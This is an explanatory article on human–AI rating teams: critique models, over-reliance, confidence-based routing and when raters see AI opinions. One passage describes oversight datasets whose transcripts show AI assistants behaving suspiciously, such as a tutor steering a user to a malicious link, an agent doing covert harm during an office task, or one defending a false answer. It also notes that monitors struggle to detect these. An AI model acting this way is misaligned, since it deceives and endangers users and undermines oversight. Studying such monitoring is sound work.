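# Designing human–AI teams for labeling and evaluation work

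## What does an AI-assisted rater do, and how is success measured?

Data labeling means having people, called raters, attach judgments to examples so that developers can use them to train or test an AI system. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, raters usually judge something the model has written, such as whether an answer is accurate, which of two answers is better, or where a piece of code will fail. Raters range from crowd workers to physicians and software engineers. Increasingly, they work with an assistant, a second AI system that criticizes the model's output, gathers evidence about it, or proposes a label.

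Developers use ratings to both train and test AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score highly on that prediction. In testing, developers use ratings to measure, for instance, how often a finished model invents facts. If raters consistently make the same mistake, training pushes the model toward answers that reflect it, and developers won't detect it in testing.

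### One false claim, with and without help

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the Suez Canal and gets eight paragraphs back. Seven are accurate, but the fifth contains the false claim that the British government paid for the canal's construction. Most of the money came from French investors and the ruler of Egypt, and Britain bought the Egyptian shares in 1875, six years after the canal opened.

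An unassisted rater has the question, the answer, a form and perhaps a search engine. She picks out the claims that look worth checking, checks as many as she has time for, and records "accurate" or "inaccurate". She may never suspect the claim in the fifth paragraph, or she may look it up, read that Britain was a large shareholder, and accept the claim. To measure how often raters miss errors like this, researchers compare their labels with a gold label, which is the label treated as correct and usually comes from several trained experts. Experts err too, so "accuracy" in this field means agreement with the gold label.

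The assistant might give the rater a critique, which is a written statement of a possible flaw, such as that the answer credits Britain with financing that came from France and Egypt. It might instead show only two quotations from web pages, or fill in the label "inaccurate" with a confidence of 80%. The rater still decides, but she now spends her time checking a suspected flaw rather than looking for one.

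The assistant may have found the same page about British shares and wrongly concluded that the claim is true. If the rater follows the assistant and misses an error she would have caught alone, that is over-reliance. Under-reliance is rejecting a critique that is correct. Anchoring, the influence of an opinion seen early on a later judgment, can produce over-reliance even in a rater who fully intends to make up her own mind.

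### Why raters need help

The Suez answer is an easy case. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed code written by ChatGPT, taking a median of about fifty minutes per example. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and look things up, but they still missed many bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

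The outputs that raters check have grown since then. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experienced engineers averaged 68 minutes per case comparing plans and code for testing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), annotators spent about 500 hours checking long AI-written research reports and complete logs of coding agents. Qualified raters are also hard to find in specialist fields, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

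### The first critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of the idea at OpenAI. The team trained a language model both to summarize some aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries, on the premise that checking a reported flaw takes less skill than finding one. Labelers saw a question about a long passage and a summary that answered it, and had to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

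Labelers who saw an assistant's critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. That increase alone doesn't show that the critiques helped, since people shown eight complaints may accept them without checking. So Saunders and colleagues had some of the summaries written to mislead, each with a deliberate flaw that only its writer knew about. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers also judged whether the other complaints were valid, and approved 73% of those from unassisted labelers and 71% of those from assisted ones, so the extra criticism was about as sound as the rest. The researchers probably made the assistant look more useful by choosing longer passages, which they did to bring out a larger effect, and by telling labelers to read only as much as they needed.

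Two years later, McAleese and colleagues turned to code. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them, so the researchers knew which flaws to look for. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did. In the team condition, reviewers started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own.

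On naturally occurring bugs, the teams wrote more thorough reviews than people alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they reported fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than it did (though more than unaided people). *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of raters who check facts, treats this as a case of a team failing to outperform the AI alone. McAleese and colleagues count it as a success, because no setting of the critic alone gave the same thoroughness with so few spurious claims. The right reading depends on what one measures and on how harmful an invented bug is compared with a missed one. CriticGPT's designers could reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other by asking for longer or shorter critiques, but they said they did not know the best balance for training.

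### Flaws caught and false alarms

Suppose a rater checks 100 chatbot answers, 20 of which contain a false claim. She flags 12 of those 20, along with 8 of the 80 sound answers. Her accuracy is 84%, because she labeled 12 bad answers and 72 good ones correctly. A second rater who marks everything "accurate" without reading it scores 80%. Because accuracy barely separates the two, studies of flaw-finding also report the share of flaws caught (60% for the first rater, zero for the second) and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items wrongly flagged (8 of 80, or 10%, for the first rater).

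A rater's error rate depends on the denominator. The careful rater's false-alarm rate is only 10%, but 8 of her 20 flags are wrong, so 40% of her complaints are false. Saunders and colleagues report the share of complaints that are valid, while *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, reports the share of sound items wrongly flagged. *EduPanel* planted errors in the AI's verdicts and asked experts how far they agreed with each verdict. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct verdicts. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). Spotting a bad verdict and acting on it are evidently separate steps, and a designer who measures only the label will not see which step failed.

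### What an average hides

Accuracy has another weakness as a measure when raters use an assistant. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 items, of which the assistant gets 60 right.

| | Correct labels, rater alone | Correct labels, rater with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right (60 items) | 42 | 54 |
| Assistant wrong (40 items) | 28 | 16 |
| All 100 items | 70 | 70 |

With the assistant, raters got 12 labels right that they would otherwise have gotten wrong, and 12 wrong that they would otherwise have gotten right. A team that looked only at the bottom row would miss this and conclude that raters ignored the assistant. A more persuasive display might change the cells to 58 and 12, increasing both kinds of influence while leaving the total at 70.

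If the assistant is right on a share *p* of items, raises rater accuracy by *g* on those items and lowers it by *h* on the others, then average accuracy changes by *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *h*. In the table, that is 0.6 × 20 points minus 0.4 × 30 points, or zero. If the same raters used an assistant that was right 90% of the time, average accuracy would rise by 15 points. But they would be just as easily misled, and would still lose 30 points on the items where the assistant is wrong, which are the items where a human check is needed.

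Jain and colleagues found nearly this pattern. Crowd workers judged single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and the analysis focused on 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, compared with 69.3% for unassisted raters. When raters saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, their accuracy rose from 71% to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy fell significantly below that of unassisted raters, and there was no significant gain overall.

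Studies of assisted rating should therefore at least report accuracy separately for items the assistant got right and items it got wrong. This split is still a coarse measure. Jain and colleagues count every wrong label on an item that the assistant got right as under-reliance, even when the rater simply misread the sentence. They also point out that an assistant can reach a wrong verdict and still display useful evidence. Comparing two groups of raters shows only the net effect. To see who changed their mind and in which direction, a study needs each rater's label from before and after they saw the assistant's output.

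### Better than whom?

A rater with AI assistance can be more accurate than one without it and still be less accurate than the AI alone. Researchers use the term "complementarity" only when the human–AI team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone.

Human–AI teams outperform both the human alone and the AI alone less often than one might hope. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of standard deviation; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than humans alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the human and the AI alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

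The team's relative performance depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the team outperformed both, by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. The suggested explanation, which the data do not test directly, is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

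The kind of task mattered too. Teams showed a loss on decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options (−0.27), and a gain on tasks that involve creating content (+0.19, though this could be chance). Most rating of AI outputs is a decision task, and often one at which the AI is already stronger. Across all 1,918 sentences in the Google DeepMind study, the AI fact-checker scored 87.7% and individual raters 75.1%. Both factors work against assisted rating. This is the argument for routing, which means sending each item to the AI or to a person, whichever is more likely to judge it well.

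The average may depend on the period, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappears when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are included. But a newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), finds a loss again. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the human or AI did better alone by 0.35. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The loss itself seems more certain than its size, since it shrinks to 0.20 without outliers but remains significant. A more important limitation may be that only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, fewer than one in ten, come with a measurement of the AI alone, which a designer would need to check whether adding a human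 improves on the AI.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) attribute the pessimism partly to how researchers run these experiments. They recoded the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave people one session, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were correct. When participants saw AI explanations without such feedback, teams did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.3), but its interval includes zero, and none of the studies had varied feedback experimentally. Feedback is at least easy to try in rating work, since any project with gold labels can use them to show raters when they were wrong.

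Much of this evidence concerns images, forecasts and medical diagnoses, and little of it comes from people rating AI outputs. A human–AI team can also be worth using even when it is less accurate than the AI alone. Where law or safety requires a human decision, the fair comparison is with the unassisted human. Developers who worry that an AI judge shares the blind spots of the model it grades also have a reason to include a human rater, even if average accuracy falls somewhat.

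### What a designer has to decide

- Which items go to people, and which the AI can label alone.
- Whether raters record a judgment before they see the AI's opinion (an independent-first workflow) or have it in front of them from the start (AI-first).
- Whether a machine fills in the label for a person to accept or correct, which the field calls pre-annotation.
- What the assistant displays. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind, in her talk *Scalable Oversight*, lists some options: a verdict or none, all the search results or only the cited evidence, or opposing arguments for different verdicts.
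- Whether raters can question the assistant or only read a fixed critique, and whether they get one assistant or several.
- Which tools they have for checking the output themselves, such as a search engine or a way to run code.
- How much time each item gets.
- How to check the raters, for example with seeded errors, known flaws that the team hides among the items to see who catches them.
- Whether to pay extra for flaws found.
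- What measured accuracy the process must reach before its labels count as reliable, and how much money that target is worth.

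## Which items should people judge?

An AI rater that beats people on average may still do worse than they do on some items. Routing, which some papers call hybridization, is meant to identify those items in advance. Its simplest form uses the AI's confidence in its own answer.

### How confidence-based routing works

A language model may answer the same question differently each time it runs, so a team can measure the AI rater's confidence by running it many times on the same item. The most common verdict becomes the AI's label, and the share of runs that gave that verdict is its confidence. If the confidence is above a chosen threshold, the team accepts the AI's label. Otherwise, people judge the item and the team uses their label instead.

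Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50 times on each sentence. In each run it split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and reached a verdict. The researchers discarded runs with output in the wrong format, which left about 33 runs per sentence.

If the AI labels the false Suez sentence "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs and "inaccurate" in 13, its final label is wrong, but its confidence is only 61%. That is below the 62% threshold that Jain and colleagues used, so the sentence would go to people, who might catch the error. If the AI had made the same mistake in 30 of the 33 runs, its confidence would be 91% and nobody would check the sentence.

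### Where the gain comes from

The DeepMind study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority vote became the gold label. A separate group of 475 crowd workers rated the same sentences without AI help, giving about 5.5 ratings per sentence. The crowd's majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Accuracy reached 89.3% with routing, where the AI labeled the sentences it was confident about and the crowd's vote decided the rest.

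The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. On these the crowd's vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Routing changes nothing on the other 1,638 sentences, so the whole gain comes from the 280. If *r* is the share of items that go to people, *h* is people's accuracy on those items and *a* is the AI's accuracy on them, then

gain over the AI alone = *r* × (*h* − *a*)

Here that is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, which is about 30 sentences. The saving in labor is larger, because people rate only 15% of the sentences, and the result is more accurate than if they rated all of them.

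Routing would miss more than half of the AI's errors. The AI mislabeled about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of those were among the 280. It was confident about the rest, so no person would see them. A team that employs people because it worries about the AI's blind spots should therefore also send them a sample of the items the AI labeled confidently.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. This inflates the result, because among many possible thresholds a few will look good by luck. The gain doesn't depend on that exact value, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. In a later round, with raters who had more practice, the same threshold gave 90.3%. But that round reused the sentences and the AI's labels, so it doesn't show how well the threshold would work on new material.

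### What routing needs

Routing works only if the AI's confidence is informative. Researchers usually ask for calibration, which means that the AI's confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so it is right on about 80% of the items where it reports 80% confidence. The DeepMind fact-checker was fairly well calibrated. But calibration isn't quite enough, because the AI's confidence also has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. An AI that is right on 70% of items and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its correct labels from its incorrect ones.

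People must also make different mistakes from the AI. If the sentences that confuse the AI confuse people just as much, *h* − *a* is zero or negative, and sending those sentences to people doesn't improve accuracy. In the DeepMind study, the crowd's accuracy fell from 80.6% overall to 71.3% on the low-confidence sentences, while the AI's fell further, from 87.7% to 60.5%.

### A test on nine kinds of question

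*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a much wider range of work. Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also directed this one. Its 1,886 items came from nine sources, including factual questions, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. For three of the sources, raters read transcripts and decide whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. The assistant may be steering a student toward a malicious link (Hidden Agenda), doing something harmful on the side while carrying out an office task (SHADE-Arena), or defending a false answer (Web of Lies).

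GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer became its label. Xu and colleagues measured confidence by the model's stated confidence rather than by how often its 20 answers agreed, because stated confidence predicted correctness better on their data. They then adjusted it to match the model's actual accuracy. The human answers came from 420 crowd workers, and the analysis used up to three answers per item.

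The team dropped one source, SimpleQA Verified, because the AI got 98.3% of it right, leaving people almost nothing to fix. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the thresholds and measured accuracy on the other 952.

| Source | Task | People (majority vote) | AI | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Factual questions that need a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
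| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Suspicious behavior by a tutor | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Suspicious behavior by an agent | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Suspicious behavior in a quiz | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
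| All 952 items | | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The last column shows one of the two best rules Xu and colleagues tried, which used the people's answer only when the AI's confidence was below one limit and the people's own confidence was above another. The gain of 0.4 points is four answers out of 952, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. They estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, barely more than the 5% false-positive rate of the usual statistical test, so the result could reflect a tiny gain or none.

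People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could have added at most about nine points. The AI's low confidence also didn't identify items where people did better. On the 122 test items made up of those with the lowest AI confidence from each source, the AI got 37.7% right and the people's majority vote got 35.2%. In the routing formula, *h* − *a* was therefore about −2.5 points, compared with +10.8 in the DeepMind study. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 53.3% on these items.

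On the suspicious-behavior transcripts, the model's confidence did not distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The best confidence measure scored about 0.8 across the mixed questions but only about 0.5 on the transcripts, and no later adjustment can fix that. The model was often confidently wrong on the SHADE-Arena transcripts, although some of those errors may come from the gold labels. The team labeled a transcript innocent if the agent hadn't completed its hidden task, so a model that correctly noticed a failed attempt could have been marked wrong.

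For such items, the type of threat or question might be a better guide than confidence. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as a tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as disguised links. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, whereas the AI did better on questions that chain several facts together. Xu and colleagues suggest using features like these to decide which items go to people, but they noticed the patterns by reading the answers afterward and haven't tested them on new items.

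### Helping people with the hard items

If people do no better than the AI on its low-confidence items, a team could try to improve people's performance. Xu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on those items.

In the first, 46 participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. About two-thirds of the improvement came from items the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items the AI had gotten wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong. They also tended to favor the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

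Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, though their raters did no worse on the AI's mistakes than unaided raters did. But it partly explains why the help was of so little use for routing, because a rater who copies the AI's correct answers only supplies labels that the team already had. Routed accuracy over all 952 items was 69.3% whether or not raters saw the two suggestions.

In the second method, GPT-5-mini broke each item into about nine subtasks and answered them. People then answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into a final one. This suited questions made of separate lookups, such as those in FACTS Search, where accuracy rose from 45% for unaided people to 55%. On QuALITY it rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people answered almost none of the subtasks there, so the gain came mostly from the AI.

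Elsewhere the method failed badly. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 50% to 8.3%, and the method got all 17 suspicious-behavior transcripts wrong. In one of them, an AI tutor had tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this item into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds and groundcover, and none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Across all low-confidence items, the method scored 29.5%, compared with 35.2% for unaided people. Each source contributed only 4 to 46 items, so the percentages for individual sources are rough, but more data wouldn't fix the flaw shown in the gardening example.

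### Why the two studies differ

The headline numbers make the results look more contradictory than they are. Routing also gained 1.6 points on FACTS Search, the source most like the DeepMind task, though the gain came from just three questions. On its 20 low-confidence items, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%. When the AI is unsure, someone with a search engine can look up a fact but can't work out an unfamiliar chemical synthesis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have changed the results on such specialist questions.

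The answer format probably also matters. Each sentence in the DeepMind study was either accurate or inaccurate, so when the AI was least confident, it was close to guessing between two options, and a moderately careful rater could beat it. Many items in the later study had more than two options or a free-text answer, so both the raters and the AI could score far below 50%.

Differences in method may also explain some of the gap. The DeepMind team had more ratings per item, measured confidence by agreement, and tuned its threshold on the test data. No experiment has varied these one at a time. The difference in *h* − *a* seems to me the most informative comparison, and a team can measure *h* − *a* in a pilot by having people and the AI label the same items.

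### Where to put the threshold

A threshold should be set at the point where people start to do better than the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that point in one experiment and tested it on new raters in a second. Their items were short true-or-false statements based on Wikipedia, not AI outputs. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers derived this estimate from the probabilities the model assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word, then corrected it against known answers.

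In the first stage, 1,501 crowd workers judged 30 statements each. They could see the AI's probability and search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Following an AI probability of *x* gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. People did better than this only when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69. At 0.5, where following the AI would be right half the time, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better by following the AI.

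The second stage compared several policies on about 2,000 new participants. The AI alone would have scored 73.3%.

| | AI's probability hidden | AI's probability shown |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every statement | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| AI labels the confident cases, people judge the rest | 74.7% | 74.9% |

Both routing policies came within half a point of what Agarwal and colleagues had predicted from the first stage. That is better evidence for a threshold than a gain measured on the data used to choose it. Routing also reduced the average human time per statement, across all statements, from about 45 seconds when people judged everything and saw the AI's probability. With routing, the average was 20 seconds if the probability was shown and 16 if it was hidden.

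After the AI's confident cases were removed, showing people its probability added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. This is unsurprising, because a probability near 0.5 gives a rater almost no information. Other kinds of assistance can still help on routed items. Jain and colleagues raised their accuracy on these items from 89.3% to 91.3% by showing raters evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people made poor use of the AI's confident predictions almost entirely because they trusted their own information too much, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers also calculated that a statistical model combining each person's estimate with the AI's could reach 75.3%, which is not significantly better than routing.

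A threshold applies only to the AI and raters a team measured it on. In the DeepMind study, individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds, and a newer AI model can shift the crossing point in the other direction. Teams that need a fixed quality standard can instead set the threshold to keep errors among the accepted labels below a stated limit.

The AI's opinion helps more when people have to judge every item. Showing them the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points, and a simpler three-level signal did just as well, at 72.5%. With either display, people were still less accurate than the AI alone.

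## Should the rater judge before seeing the AI's opinion?

Once an item reaches a human rater, the team has to decide when to show her the assistant's opinion. Seeing it immediately may save her work, but it may also lead her to repeat the assistant's mistakes. If she sees it only after she has made up her mind, she may ignore it.

### The two workflows on screen

In an AI-first workflow, a rater checking the Suez answer sees the user's question, the eight paragraphs and the assistant's opinion (such as "accurate, 61% confident") on one screen. She reads as much as she wants, picks a label and submits it. Some versions also fill in the label for her.

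An independent-first workflow spreads the same work over several screens. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, follows the standard laboratory procedure. The first screen presents the case. On the second, the participant makes a prediction and rates her confidence on a seven-point scale. The third shows the AI's prediction with an explanation, and she must select the features the AI highlighted to prove that she read it. On the last screen, she makes a final prediction and rates her confidence again. The Suez rater would likewise record "accurate" or "inaccurate," see the assistant's opinion, and then keep or change her label, and the team would store both labels.

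The usual reason for having the rater judge first is to avoid anchoring. In the proposed mechanism, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) summarizes it, people start from the first value they see, even an uninformative one, and don't adjust far enough from it. But a rater who judges first also has an anchor, her own first answer.

### Corrections minus overturned judgments

Whichever order a team chooses, the following identity holds, with every term a share of all items:

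final accuracy = unaided accuracy + wrong judgments the AI corrects − right judgments the AI overturns

With gold labels, an independent-first team can count the last two terms directly, while an AI-first team can estimate only their net effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater labels 100 items as accurate or inaccurate and would get 70 right alone. When the assistant's answer differs from the one she would give alone, she ends up with the assistant's two-thirds of the time if she sees it first, but one-third of the time if she has already committed to her own. She can't tell good advice from bad, so these rates are the same whether the assistant is right or wrong.

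| | Assistant right on 85 items | Assistant right on 55 items |
|---|---|---|
| Rater wrong alone, assistant right | 24 | 12 |
| Rater right alone, assistant wrong | 9 | 27 |
| Final labels right, AI-first | 70 + 16 − 6 = 80 | 70 + 8 − 18 = 60 |
| Final labels right, independent-first | 70 + 8 − 3 = 75 | 70 + 4 − 9 = 65 |

Seeing the AI's opinion first helps the rater get five more items right with the strong assistant and makes her get five fewer right with the weak one. If *h* is the rater's accuracy alone, *a* is the assistant's, and *q* is the share of disagreements in which she gives way, whether the assistant is right or wrong, her final accuracy is *h* + *q* × (*a* − *h*). Giving way more often therefore helps her only when the assistant is the better judge. To be more accurate than both herself alone and the assistant, she would have to accept good advice more often than bad.

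Judging before seeing the AI's opinion can protect raters from an assistant that is weaker than they are, and it may make them better at telling good advice from bad. The protection matters most after routing, when people may be judging items on which they outperform the assistant, as they did in the DeepMind study.

### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Radiologists face the same choice in breast screening, and one of the more detailed comparisons comes from veterinary radiology. For *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 19 radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. The AI gave a confidence for every finding, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight first judged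 the findings on their own, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers. A finding counted as present in the gold label if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists in the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the independent-first group. The flag itself seems to have influenced the radiologists. In the AI-first group, they reported 20% of findings with AI confidence just below the flagging threshold (55–59%) and 48% of those just above it (60–65%). In the independent-first group, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%. The AI-first group's extra agreement with the AI came mostly from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health. On critical findings, the two groups were almost equal, at 67% and 65%.

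The extra agreement hardly affected accuracy, which was 91% for the AI-first group, 90% for the independent-first group and 94% for the AI alone. Accuracy is a weak measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present and marking everything absent would have scored 93%. But the groups also missed similar shares of the findings that were present, 16% and 17%. On the findings with the most reliable gold labels, the AI-first group was slightly more accurate than the independent-first group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Anchoring would produce this pattern, but differences this small could be due to chance.

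The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags, so the AI's opinion can't have changed their accuracy by more than 0.7 points in either direction. They found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first added no detectable time.

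With 11 people in one group and 8 in the other, a few unusual radiologists could create or hide differences of this size. The gap between 71% and 65% had a *p*-value of 0.07, which counts as significant only because Fogliato and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1 instead of the customary 0.05. They also say their experiment was too small to detect minor differences in accuracy. The evidence for anchoring is suggestive, and the study can't show which order gives better diagnoses.

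### Larger experiments with crowd workers

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. One had people judge the meal first and then see the AI's suggestion, another had them click a button to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 crowd workers looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

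On questions the AI got wrong, unaided people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. This fell to 8% when they saw the AI's suggestion at once, and was 27% with cognitive forcing. But forcing made no significant difference across all questions. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points on the questions the AI got right.

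These figures pool the three forcing designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so a button or a delay may work as well as a recorded first judgment. But when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), people predicted slightly better when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. In one task, 1,156 crowd workers estimated the risk that defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it. In the other, 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each made 40 predictions between 0% and 100%, and a prediction's score was one minus its squared error. In the first task, people who saw the algorithm's estimate at once closed 46% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm, while those who predicted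 first and then revised closed 60%. In the second task, the figures were 68% and 82%. The raw differences were only 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations.

Participants' first predictions, made before they saw the algorithm's estimate for that case, already showed most of the improvement over unaided people. In the pretrial task, people who never saw the algorithm scored 0.750, while participants' first predictions scored 0.772 and their final predictions 0.782. Green and Chen conclude that the estimates on earlier cases had trained participants to predict better. Judging first may therefore help partly as practice, because the rater can compare her answer with the algorithm's on every case.

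### A trial on written cases

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) is closer to rating work because its material was text. In the study, 70 physicians used a customized version of GPT-4 to diagnose written cases based on real patients. Some could use it from the start. Others first wrote their own answers using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into it for a second opinion. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

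Those first answers scored 75% on average, and the answers physicians gave after the AI's help scored 82%. Physicians who had the AI from the start scored 85%, which was not significantly higher than 82%, but they scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. They were also about a minute faster per case (631 seconds against 688), a difference that became significant only after the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

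| Experiment and measure | AI's opinion first | Person judges first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, accuracy on X-ray findings | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Buçinca and colleagues, correct ingredient | 56% | 57% (three forcing designs pooled) | 75% |
| Green and Chen, score on pretrial risk | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.803 |
| Green and Chen, score on loan risk | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.823 |
| Everett and colleagues, score on written cases | 85% | 82% | 87% |

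The differences between the two orders are small, and neither order is consistently better. The AI alone did best in every row, although Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between it and the assisted physicians. None of these tasks involved rating AI outputs. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 practitioners carry out 72 code reviews, with or without an automatically generated review to start from. This design can test whether the generated review helps, but not when a reviewer should see it.

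### Why good advice goes unused

The main objection to having raters judge first is that people rarely change an answer once they have given it. The radiologists are an extreme case, but others resist too. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, participants who had already answered wrongly when a correct recommendation appeared switched to the right answer in 15 instances and kept a wrong one in 51.

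In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) measured this resistance across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's judgment, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. People could partly tell good advice from bad, but they turned down most of the good advice. The AI disagreed correctly in about 21% of cases and incorrectly in 13%, so the identity gives a gain of 0.34 × 21 − 0.20 × 13, or about 4.5 points. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have gained about 8 points.

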